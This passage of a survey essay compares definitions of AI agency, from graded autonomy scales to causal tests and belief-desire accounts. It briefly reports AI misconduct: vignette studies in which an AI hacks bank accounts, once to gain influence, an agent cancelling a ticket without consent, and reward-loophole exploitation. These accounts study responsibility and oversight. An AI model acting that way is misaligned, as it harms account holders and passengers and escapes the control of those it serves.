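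There is a case for the older position, because some behaviour appears only in groups. Wooldridge and Jennings included social ability among their four criteria for an agent in 1995. Plaat and colleagues describe experiments in which language models played a naming game, where pairs of players try to agree on a name for something. The whole population settled on shared names, although each model interacted only with its partners. Strong collective biases also emerged among models that had seemed unbiased individually. Testing only single agents would have missed these effects.

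These experiments are a good reason to study groups, but they don't show that a system must interact with others to be an agent. A coding agent may spend a night fixing a program without exchanging messages with anyone until it finishes, yet it still chooses actions and responds to the results. If an agent only needed to be capable of interacting, the criterion would exclude hardly anything, because almost any chatbot can hold a conversation. Plaat and colleagues also acknowledge that the social settings rely partly on abilities that ordinary language models already have.

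It is also unclear what counts as another agent. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer who talks to an airline's agent, while in real use the customer is a person. If only artificial agents count, the airline's program interacts with another agent in the test but not in real use. Sumers and colleagues give a harder case, in which one prompt proposes actions and another evaluates them. They suggest treating the two prompts as one agent if each was designed to depend on the other, and as two if each would be useful separately. They add that practitioners may choose whichever description suits their work, as long as they are consistent. That is fine for a design method, but a definition of agency shouldn't depend on such a choice.

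Interaction is therefore better treated as a use of agents, or as a setting for research. Xi and colleagues come close to this view when they describe five stages of progress, from learning from a fixed body of text to taking part in social life. In their account, a single agent with perception and action can reach the fourth stage, and only a group might reach the fifth. Whether a group does better work than a single agent is a separate question that needs evidence about performance.

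### The 2025 agenda and what has moved

Plaat and colleagues end their survey with a research agenda on five themes. The table compares this agenda with the limitations listed in van Duijn and colleagues' book (October 2026) and with Liu and colleagues' open problems. The matches are approximate because the three lists use different headings.

| Theme | Plaat and colleagues, 2025 | Van Duijn and colleagues, 2026 | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
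|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Finetune on reasoning produced during use; keep reinforcement learning stable; add signals such as speech | More diverse artificial data; easy tasks before hard ones | Finding which steps in a long task deserve credit |
| Hallucination | Self-verification; study of the model's internal workings; open-ended worlds for exploration | Detectors based on the model's internal confidence | More accurate models of the environment |
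| Agent behaviour | Larger simulations and role-playing; reasoning in small models; models of human behaviour and society | Whether simulated behaviour is realistic | Training agents to work together |
| Self-reflection | Reflection inside the model; metacognition and personality; automated scientific discovery | Long-term memory; consciousness | Reasoning that the model doesn't write out |
| Safety | Responsibility and liability; privacy and fairness; wider uses for assistants | Liability; crime; safety limits on planning | Rules for models, agents and groups of agents |

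Finetuning has advanced the most of the items on the research agenda. In 2025, Plaat and colleagues noted that most reasoning methods discarded the model's intermediate steps after reaching an answer. Van Duijn and colleagues now describe training on such steps as an existing practice that gives good results. The difficulty has shifted to long tasks. Suppose an airline agent searches for the wrong date in its third call and books the wrong flight in its fifth. A reward based only on the final booking marks the run as a failure but doesn't identify the third call as the cause. Liu and colleagues call this a central open problem. They want methods that assign credit to individual words, tool calls and changes to memory, and that still work when the task changes.

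Research on hallucination has advanced, though the problem remains. The 2025 agenda recommended mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations a model performs internally. Van Duijn and colleagues report that researchers have since used it to identify circuits responsible for hallucination, and they suggest a detector that would flag answers that don't match the model's internal signs of confidence. Liu and colleagues propose giving agents a world model, which predicts what an action will do. But they warn that developers usually train world models on short tasks or in a single environment, so the predictions may fail on longer tasks or in other environments.

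For agent behaviour, the 2025 agenda prioritised larger simulations, because some patterns appear only in large groups and simulations of complex agents were often small. It also recommended distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output, to reduce the cost. One simulator in the survey, OASIS, could already handle a million simple agents. Van Duijn and colleagues now worry more about whether the behaviour is realistic. They report that the prompt strongly influences what simulated agents do, so a simulation may partly reproduce what its designers wrote, however large it is.

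The questions about self-reflection have changed too. Plaat and colleagues asked whether a model could reflect on its work internally, without an outside program managing the process. They also asked whether this would amount to metacognition (thinking about thinking), and whether stored memories give an agent a personality. Liu and colleagues take up what they call latent reasoning, which happens in the model's internal numbers and never appears as text. It may be faster than written reasoning, but people can't read it to find out why an agent failed, so they ask how to make it auditable.

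Automated scientific discovery, once only a prospect, is now in ordinary use. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly use agents in their work. It also discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that if AI can answer research questions of any difficulty, people may lose their sense of which ones are hard and which would lead to major advances. Van Duijn and colleagues are more sceptical about what agents can discover. They cite a 2025 study in which models produced no new hypotheses or substantial scientific improvements, but that result is out of date for the models of late 2026.

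Safety is the part of the agenda that has changed least. The 2025 survey raised the question of who is responsible when a trading assistant hallucinates or a robot makes a wrong inference, and van Duijn and colleagues raise it again in nearly the same words. They add crime as a concern, especially fraud by agents that can pass for people. Liu and colleagues explain that responsibility is hard to assign because a failure may result from several components interacting over a long period, while most existing tests and safeguards cover short tasks.

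Some newer topics had little or no place in the first agenda. Memory was a minor point under self-reflection in 2025 but comes first among the limitations in the book. Van Duijn and colleagues also discuss "overthinking", in which more reasoning makes a model less effective. Liu and colleagues add personalisation, in which agents adapt to one user's preferences over many conversations. Personalisation creates a conflict that the 2025 agenda didn't consider, because the fastest way to complete today's task may not be the one that keeps the user's trust.

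### The missing theme of measurement

The 2025 agenda has no entry on how to measure agents, although the survey acknowledges the problem elsewhere. It states that progress in machine learning depends on the availability of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. It also discusses AgentBoard, a project whose developers argued that a good test needs varied tasks, several rounds of interaction and an environment that the agent can see only in part, and that no existing benchmark met all three conditions.

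Other surveys cover measurement more fully. In 2023, Xi and colleagues proposed evaluating agents on their usefulness, social ability, values and capacity to keep improving. Liu and colleagues devote a long section to benchmarks, and two of their open problems include a question about evaluation. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a systematic review, calls for field studies, evaluations over long periods and comparisons with people doing the same work.

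The omission matters because most items on the 2025 agenda are methods or topics, with no stated result that would count as progress. An airline could turn one of them, "Use Self Verification", into a question by running the same model on the same requests with and without a second check, then comparing the number of wrong bookings in its database. It would also have to allow both versions the same amount of computation, because the version without the check could use the computation it saves to make a second attempt.

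Even a careful comparison of final bookings would miss some failures. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes a separate agenda for computer science as a whole, which includes revising the assumption that a program's correctness is defined when it finishes. If an agent cancels a ticket before looking for another seat and happens to find one, the database ends up correct, but the agent took a risk that the passenger had not agreed to, and only a record of the steps would reveal it.

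## The view that agency comes in degrees

Willison's "tools in a loop" and Plaat and colleagues' three abilities both leave some systems hard to classify. An airline program may follow a script to take payment but let a model choose the flight, and a coding agent may reason and act for hours without meeting another agent. On the graded view, such systems are hard to classify only because people want a yes-or-no answer. Reporting how much of each agent-like feature a system has is more informative.

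*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) lists what makes researchers call a system "more agentic": a more complex environment, goals it pursues without being told how, and less user supervision. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) argues against relying on the word "agent" alone. She cites two papers about "agents" from one AI conference. One connected several language models to make medical decisions, while the other used reinforcement learning to train players for games such as hide-and-seek.

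### Which features to grade

Bent prefers "agenticness" to "agency" because philosophers use "agency" for the capacity to act intentionally, and she leaves open whether AI systems have that capacity. Her scheme still begins with a yes-or-no test. To count as an agent, a system must make lasting changes to its environment, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions, which rules out simple chatbots. Systems that pass receive a grade of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions.

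| Dimension | Example at the threshold grade | Example at the advanced grade |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | A robot arm picks up parts from fixed places | A household robot combines utensils to cook a meal |
| Learning and adaptation | Engineers retrain a document classifier in batches | A traffic system applies what worked in one district to another |
| Autonomy | A trading program halts when it meets a known error | A factory controller works out a response to an unfamiliar breakdown |
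| Goal-directed behaviour | A stock program rearranges a warehouse as supplies change | A teaching system sets and revises a student's learning goals |
| Temporal coherence (consistent memory and state over time) | A smart home remembers recent temperature settings | A research system recalls failed experiments from months ago |

Bent rates a personal assistant that books travel and makes calls as intermediate on every dimension except learning, where she puts it at the threshold. Her test for whether something is an agent at all is less consistent than her grades. She excludes old-fashioned expert systems partly because they don't learn, although learning is not one of her three requirements, and she counts a robot vacuum cleaner that can't improve with experience as an agent.

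Bent's grades are qualitative. Lassiter and Bent try to make them measurable with a public compendium of tests and formulas for each dimension. One test of environmental interaction, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for overlooking a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An airline agent that makes the best use of a tool seven times, misuses one twice and overlooks a better one once in ten opportunities scores (7 − 2 − 0.5)/10 = 0.45. The compendium measures autonomy partly by the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in, and goal-directed behaviour partly by the share of tasks completed.

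Some of the measures fit their dimensions poorly. Under learning, Lassiter and Bent list response time and cost per task, which show how quickly an agent works and how much it costs to run, but not whether it learns. They list the gain in performance after a few worked examples, which does test learning, under goal-directed behaviour. Temporal coherence has the weakest support. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which compares the attributes in many definitions of agentic AI, found this one only in Bent's work, and the compendium takes most of its measures from a single 2026 source. One of these measures compares a system's internal states after it receives the same test input at two different times. Lassiter and Bent read a low value as a sign of instability, although a perfectly stable system would score zero.

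Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, chose their dimensions to help regulators match oversight to risk. They grade each from 0 to 5:

- autonomy, from complete dependence on a person (A.0) to performing all tasks without oversight (A.5);
- efficacy, the system's power to affect its environment (E.0 to E.5);
- goal complexity, from no goal (GC.0) to generating its own goals without limit (GC.5);
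- generality, from no useful task (G.0) to every human cognitive task (G.5).

A system's efficacy depends on how much it can change its environment and on what kind of environment that is. In a "mediated" environment, the system affects the world only through people who act on its output.

| Where the system operates | It only observes | It makes small changes | It makes substantial, lasting changes | It has near-total control |
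|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a simulation | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| In a mediated environment | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| In the physical world | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

An airline's booking database fits none of the three rows, because it is real but not physical, and the agent changes it without a human intermediary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had the same difficulty with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that could operate software. They describe its environment as mainly mediated, with some direct influence through software calls, and settle on E.3.

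Their four example profiles show why a single ranking is often impossible. In the order autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores (3, 3, 4, 3), ChatGPT-3.5 (2, 2, 3, 3), a Waymo self-driving car (4, 4, 4, 2) and the Go program AlphaGo (3, 1, 2, 1). One system is clearly more agentic than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, Claude is more agentic than ChatGPT but can't be ranked against the Waymo car, which is more autonomous and less general. Three of the six possible pairs can't be ranked this way. Adding up the scores would rank all four systems, but it would assume that a point of generality is worth the same as a point of efficacy, and nothing in the scheme supports that.

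### Two meanings of a "level of autonomy"

Autonomy appears in both lists, and researchers have built separate scales for it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, so the paper's five levels describe the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user needs | Example from 2025 |
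|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans | Starting or approving each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Taking over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Does most of the work and asks for advice | Giving detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4 | Approver | Asks only when stuck or before a consequential action | Approving, under conditions the user can set | Devin, a coding agent |
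| L5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | An emergency off switch | Voyager |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability. They imagine five versions of an agent, all with the same model and tools, that are asked for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. At L1, the user finds the sources and the agent summarises them on request. At L3, the agent plans the research but asks the user which areas to explore further. At L5, it delivers a finished report. Because the model and tools stay the same, capability can't distinguish the levels.

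They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) grades the two separately and adds that reversibility depends on the action, not on who approved it, so a cancelled ticket is no easier to restore if the passenger agreed to the cancellation.

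Other researchers now use Feng and colleagues' levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses them to classify products, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) specifies stricter controls at higher levels.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, sorts systems into six levels by what they can do and decide alone. A factory arm that repeats fixed motions is at L0, a grammar checker that suggests corrections is at L1, and a robot vacuum that cleans by itself but needs help with new obstacles is at L2. An L3 system also recognises when to hand over to a person. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if the wound bleeds unexpectedly. An L4 system works continuously but people can override it, and an L5 system needs no oversight. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) puts the agents it studied at L2, because they could send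 email and run commands but could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) ties autonomy even more closely to capability, defining it by the most complex tasks an agent can reliably complete without help. By that definition, a highly capable agent that must ask permission before every step is still highly autonomous, but Feng and colleagues would put it near the bottom of their scale. An airline needs both measures, because the first describes what the agent could do unaided and the second describes what the airline lets it do.

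### Three systems on two schemes

The next table applies Feng and colleagues' levels and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions to three imaginary systems. The chatbot searches the web and answers questions. The airline agent chooses a new flight by itself but needs the passenger's approval before changing the booking. The coding agent works overnight in a disposable copy of a company's code. Nobody can redirect it while it works, but a developer can shut it down.

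| System | User's role | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search chatbot | L1 | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Airline agent with approval | L4 | A.3 | E.3 | GC.3 | G.2 |
| Overnight coding agent | L5 | A.4 | E.2 | GC.4 | G.2 |

The chatbot's last four grades are the ones Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5. The other grades are judgments, and some could reasonably be one level higher or lower. The airline agent gets E.3 by analogy with Claude 3.5. The coding agent gets E.2 because it can make large changes, but only in a copy that the company can throw away.

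The coding agent ranks first and the chatbot last on Feng and colleagues' levels, which are based on the user's role. The airline agent ranks first on efficacy because its mistakes affect a real booking, and the chatbot ranks first on generality. If the company let the coding agent release its changes directly to customers, its efficacy would rise, but the agent would stay at L5. The user's role is therefore a poor guide to how much damage an error could do.

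Mirsky's scale could reverse the order of the two more autonomous systems. An airline agent that recognises a case it can't handle and transfers the passenger to an employee has the ability that marks L3. A coding agent that works all night on a task it can't do lacks that ability and belongs at L2, even though nobody supervises it.

### Objections and replies

Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. This is a problem for anyone who thinks autonomy and capability are separate, and it also affects Feng and colleagues' own proposal for measuring autonomy. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold T, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches T. The agent's autonomy level is the highest one at which it reaches T.

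An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with advice would be at L5 if T is 65%, L4 if T is 80% and L3 if T is 90%. With T fixed, a better model could raise the agent's level even if the developers hadn't changed how they meant people to use it. This is because the procedure measures how much help an agent needs, whereas Feng and colleagues define its level by how much involvement its design allows.

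Developers can keep the distinction if they report both results. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for what its operator allows. The capability level informs the permission level but doesn't determine it. An airline might find that its agent could safely work at L5 but keep it at L4 because passengers want to approve changes to their own trips. But this reply means giving up the idea of a single autonomy score.

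Another objection is that the dimensions may not be independent. Bent accepts that they interact, since an agent with a better memory can model its environment better, and one that learns can pursue more complex goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise expect better reasoning to raise both autonomy and goal complexity. If the grades always rose together, a reader would learn little more from five of them than from one.

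The existing profiles suggest that the dimensions of agency don't always rise together. The Waymo car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and lower on generality. But four hand-graded examples can't establish how strongly the dimensions are related. Researchers would need to grade many systems, using a separate test for each dimension, and check whether any dimension can be predicted from the others. If goal complexity always predicted temporal coherence, for instance, researchers could drop temporal coherence from the profile.

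The most practical difficulty is that a law on AI agents has to state which systems it covers, and a profile such as (A.3, E.3, GC.3, G.2) contains no threshold for deciding that. Defenders can point to self-driving cars, whose regulation is based partly on a graded scale, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test agents and issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which each can operate. A certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after adding a tool.

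This is a good reply to the objection that degrees of agency are useless in law. Legislators can set a limit on a graded scale, much as they set speed limits, and different limits can apply to ticket sales and surgery. Someone still has to choose the limit, and the scale must be precise enough to make it enforceable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that their dimensions still lack agreed metrics. Lassiter and Bent add that the generality levels depend on "mastery" of tasks, which has no definition. An airline and its supplier could disagree about whether an agent was at G.2 or G.3 and have no test to settle it.

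Feng and colleagues also worry that users at L4 will approve actions without reading them, in which case two agents with the same certificate could receive very different supervision. For now, it would be better for contracts to name specific powers. Both parties can check a rule such as "The agent may not cancel a ticket without the passenger's recorded consent" in the harness and its logs.

### How people assign responsibility as autonomy rises

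Courts often rely on common-sense ideas of causation, so it matters whether ordinary people's judgments change by degrees as an AI becomes more autonomous. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this with short stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts after interacting with a user. They adopted Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account of agents but varied only one of its dimensions, autonomy.

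In the main comparison, about 160 people from Britain and the United States each read one of three versions. In the low-agency version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts. In the medium-agency version, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses to hack. In the high-agency version, the AI also decides to gather money in the first place, because it wants more influence. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much the AI and the user had each caused the losses and how much each deserved blame.

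| AI's agency | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: user sets goal and means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium: AI chooses the means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High: AI sets goal and means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants held the user less responsible and the AI more responsible in the medium version than in the low one. Carro and Lagnado attribute this partly to perceived autonomy, but the user's intentions also differed. The user orders a crime in the low version and makes an innocent request in the medium one, so participants might have held the user less responsible in the medium version even if they had thought the AI equally autonomous in both.

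A further study reversed the roles, with an AI asking a person to make money and the person choosing to hack accounts. Participants rated the person above 90 as a cause and the AI below 30. In the original medium version, where the AI made that choice, it had scored 80 and the user 51. People therefore held a human more responsible than an AI in the same role, whether that role was giving the instruction or choosing the crime.

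Ratings also depended on how a story described the AI. In one study, Carro and Lagnado divided the medium-agency AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. Participants rated the tool at 78 and the model at 69, while the user's rating fell to 25, about half its level when the AI was a single system. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered the user's rating but barely changed the AI's.

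All the studies used variations on one fictional crime, and survey ratings may not predict what a jury would decide. Still, the similarity between the results for the medium and high versions fits poorly with a finely graded scale. An AI that sets its own goal has much more autonomy than one that only chooses the means, yet the average causality ratings differed by less than two points, which was not statistically significant. The participants seem to have cared mainly about who chose to commit the crime, which is closer to a yes-or-no question than to a five-level scale.

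## The view that an agent must adapt to consequences or hold goals of its own

Some researchers count a system as an agent only if it acts because of what its actions will bring about, so that it would act differently if they had other effects. Others also require the system to have beliefs and goals of its own. These are the most demanding requirements for agency, and under them, producing the tool calls that hack an account does not by itself mean that an AI chose to hack it. An airline program could run tools in a loop and be rated highly autonomous without meeting either requirement.

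### The causal definition

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The paper contrasts a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe with a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. The rock would not grow to fit a wider pipe, but the firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Both produce the best result in their current conditions, so an observer can tell them apart only by changing those conditions and seeing which one adapts.

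Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it may slip the other way. They separate the variables in this example from the mechanisms, which are the rules that determine each variable's value.

| Variable in the world | Mechanism behind it |
|---|---|
| D: the direction the mouse chooses | The mouse's policy |
| X: the square where it ends up | The chance p that it doesn't slip, here 0.75 |
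| U: 1 if it gets the cheese, 0 if not | The chance q that the cheese is on the right, here 0.9 |

The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

left: (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30

so it should go right. If someone moves the cheese so that q falls to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that finds out will start going left. A change in the mechanism behind U has then changed the mechanism behind D. Kenton and colleagues look for this kind of dependence, and their test for it has four steps:

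1. List the variables and the mechanism behind each one.
2. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and let the system learn about the change. Record whether its policy changes.
3. Disconnect the action from its effects, for example by putting the mouse on the same square whatever it chooses. If its policy no longer responds to where the cheese is, the mouse had been adapting for the sake of the consequences, and D is a decision.
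4. Disconnect each possible goal from whatever it leads to. If the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means. The cheese leads to nothing further in this world and the mouse still responds to it, so the cheese is the goal.

The changes in step 2 have to last, because a mouse that learns only between trials can't respond to a change within a single trial. Picking the mouse up once and putting it down on the left changes X in that trial only, whereas making the floor less icy in every trial changes p.

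Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent responds optimally to each change. The procedure can fail when the assumptions don't hold. In one of their examples, a person and a robot have exactly the same goal, and the procedure treats them as a single agent. It might therefore treat a passenger and an airline program as a single agent if the program's only goals were the passenger's.

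### Four systems and the causal test

Franklin and Graesser counted a thermostat as an agent, but Kenton and colleagues do not. If the heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold and make the room colder. However, the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat *together with its design process* as an agent.

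They treat most reinforcement learning systems the same way. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and doesn't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so the agent is the whole process.

Language models complicate this verdict, because a model with fixed parameters can still respond to new information in its prompt. Suppose an airline's search for direct flights fails, and the agent reads the error message and looks for connecting flights instead. Its action has changed, but its policy has not if the policy is the function π(aₜ | hₜ) from the whole history to the next action. That function already made a search for connecting flights likely after such an error. A script with one "if" statement could make the same switch, so a single failed search doesn't show that the agent's policy adapts.

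A better test would change the tools' effects partway through a run and keep them changed until it ends. Suppose tool A holds a seat and tool B releases it, and the airline swaps their effects but not their names. A script written to hold a seat would keep calling A. A capable model that saw the results of a few calls could work out that the effects had been swapped and call B. As a control, the airline could disconnect both tools from its seats. An agent that chose tools only by their effects would then have no reason to prefer either one.

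The model's function from histories to actions never changed, but that need not disqualify it as an agent, since someone could also represent a person's whole life as one fixed function from experiences to actions. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because they adapt when told that their actions will have different consequences. By that standard, a model that adapts to what it reads should count too, at least while the information stays in its context. If compaction removes the results of the early calls, the model may go back to calling A.

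| System | Change | Does the running system adapt? | Does it adapt if design and training count as part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater starts to cool | No | Yes, if the designers know |
| Model with fixed parameters that never sees its results | A tool's effect changes | No | Yes, through retraining |
| Model in training | Different actions earn the reward | Yes | Yes |
| Model with fixed parameters that sees its results in a loop | Two tools swap effects | Yes, while the results stay in context | Yes |

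Whether the thermostat, or the model that never sees its results, counts as an agent depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that calling anything an agent depends on four prior choices: the system's boundary, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Kenton and colleagues accept a similar point. They describe a learning program in which one part selects actions and another predicts rewards. A detailed model of the program contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains one.

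People usually have a reason for asking, and that reason guides where to draw the boundary. A developer who wants to know whether a system will learn to exploit a loophole in its reward should include the training process. A passenger whose booking depends on a tool that broke this morning needs to know what the running system will do.

### A textbook definition that requires learning

Van Duijn and colleagues' definition, on which agents use feedback to adapt their policy, sounds much like the causal one, but Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system *would* adapt if circumstances changed. Their firm remains an agent even if its customers never change and it always charges the same price. Van Duijn and colleagues describe agents as systems that actually learn from experience, and call this their most important feature. An airline agent that got every booking right with the same policy would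 have nothing to learn, so it could meet the causal definition but fail van Duijn and colleagues'.

The textbook applies its own definition loosely. It lists five styles of agent, and in three of them the user writes a prompt that never changes. The simplest is a plain query, such as asking GPT-2 to finish a sentence about how Lily felt after she missed her train. The model takes no action in the world and receives no feedback. Only the other two styles clearly meet the definition. In one, a harness revises the prompt based on earlier results. In the other, training also changes the model's parameters. Van Duijn and colleagues accept both as ways of learning, so they would presumably count the agent that worked out that the airline had swapped its tools. They add that few published studies report stable learning in either style.

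### Whether the same agent persists

A system that adapts also has to remain the same system while it does so. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that systems built on language models struggle to meet this condition, and therefore struggle to meet any standard definition of an agent. They set out four requirements:

- identifiability: an observer can tell the agent apart from its environment and from other agents;
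- continuity: it remains the same agent during a run;
- persistence: it remains the same agent from one run to the next, and small disturbances don't transform it;
- consistency: its statements and actions don't contradict each other or its objectives.

Perrier and Bennett blame four features of language models. A model keeps no state between calls. It samples its output, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Small changes in wording can have large effects. And everything reaches the model as text, including the description of what it is and what it is for, so misleading text can change how it interprets its situation.

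People who hold this view don't think a harness solves the problem. A memory store only adds text to the prompt, and the model may still contradict that text. Two agents can also run on the same model and share part of a memory store, which makes it hard to draw a boundary between them. Suppose an airline's agent promises a passenger on Monday to waive a fee, and the agent that answers the passenger on Tuesday has no record of the promise. It is unclear whether the same agent broke its promise or a different agent answered on Tuesday.

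Perrier and Bennett respond to the objection that people and companies vary too. They argue that a person persists however others describe them, and that a company persists because of stable legal practices. The company example weakens their case, because if outside practices can give a company an identity, an airline could do something similar for its agent by fixing the model version, keeping one memory store for each agent and honouring commitments made in earlier runs. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* treats persistence as a defining property of agentic systems, which accumulate state and experience over long periods. It describes whole systems, whereas Perrier and Bennett start from the model.

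Their best reply is that such practices make the airline answerable for a promise without making the model keep it. They acknowledge that how often a model departs from its own record is an empirical question, and they report no measurements. They propose that developers test an agent's identity before, during and after deployment.

The causal definition suggests that such a test should look for what causes a system to change, since Perrier and Bennett agree that a system that never changes is not an agent. An airline agent, for example, should act differently when a tool's effects change but not when a passenger rephrases a request. Researchers could vary the effects and the wording separately and report how strongly the agent responds to each.

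### Beliefs, desires and intentions

An older tradition built goals into the program. In a belief-desire-intention agent, beliefs represent how the environment is, desires represent how the agent would like it to be, and intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing. Van Duijn and colleagues trace these agents to work on logical reasoning and to cognitive science, where researchers used them to model human thought. An airline agent of this kind might have the belief that a ticket is basic economy, the desire that the passenger fly on Thursday, and the intention to cancel and rebook, each stored in the program's memory where an engineer could find it.

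An agent can store a goal that came from someone else. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) starts from a working definition that requires perception, action and goal-directedness, but allows any goal. It notes that stronger definitions require goals that are in some way intrinsic to the agent, such as goals that serve its own interests. The airline's agent gets its goal from the passenger and the company and has nothing to gain from the trip, so it can satisfy the working definition but not the stronger ones.

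Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some language agents do have beliefs and desires. Their main example is the simulated town by Park and colleagues, in which each character has a file of observations, reflections and plans written in English. The program feeds the relevant sentences to the model, which uses them to plan the character's day. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare these characters with three philosophical accounts:

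- Dispositionalism: to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The character with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited the other residents, asked them what activities they wanted and included their suggestions.
- Interpretationism: to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that makes sense as rational in the light of them. Without the goal of a party, little would connect that character's many conversations.
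- Representationalism: a belief or desire is an internal representation with the right content and the right causal powers. The sentences in the file have a meaning, and they help cause what the character does.

They acknowledge exceptions, since some accounts of desire require conscious experience and others define mental states by the detailed workings of the human mind, which a language agent doesn't share. They also doubt that a language model has stable enough desires to be an agent without the surrounding program. Unlike Perrier and Bennett, who have a similar doubt, they think memory and planning files supply what the model lacks.

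Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also need to explain why a puppet doesn't have desires, since a skilled puppeteer can make it behave as if it did. They answer that the explanation of everything the puppet does depends on the puppeteer's thoughts about what the puppet is doing. By this standard, an airline program would be a puppet if its operator dictated every tool call, but if it chose its own calls, it would not be a puppet merely because a passenger had supplied the goal.

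Sceptics reply that a system can behave as if it had desires without having them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review evidence that people attribute minds very readily. Viewers of a short animation described geometric shapes as chasing and fearing one another, and users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, credited it with understanding. Freire and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of genuine intentionality in language models, and that any claim of it needs more support than the usefulness of describing models in those terms.

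Much of this disagreement is about how to read the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He observed that people can often predict a chess program best by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen. Freire and colleagues treat this as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the program really is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Dennett's statement that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". If Dennett meant that literally, sceptics cannot require anything more of such a system before agreeing that it has beliefs.

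The sceptics' reply has less force against representationalism, because the sentences in a character's file exist and changing them changes what the character does. Even so, a sentence that states a goal is weak evidence that the system pursues it. If the character could see that its party invitations had stopped reaching anyone but kept sending them, its file would still state a desire to hold a party, but its behaviour would not be directed at holding one. The causal test can therefore help assess claims about desire, although it can't show whether the system experiences anything.

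### Measuring how hard a model pursues a goal

Some researchers set aside what a goal really is and measure behaviour. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues interpret agency as goal-directedness, meaning acting as if trying to direct the world in a particular direction. One of them, Tom Everitt, also worked on the causal definition and later led an attempt to measure goal-directedness in language models.

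A model's success rate is a poor measure, because a model can fail through lack of ability however hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

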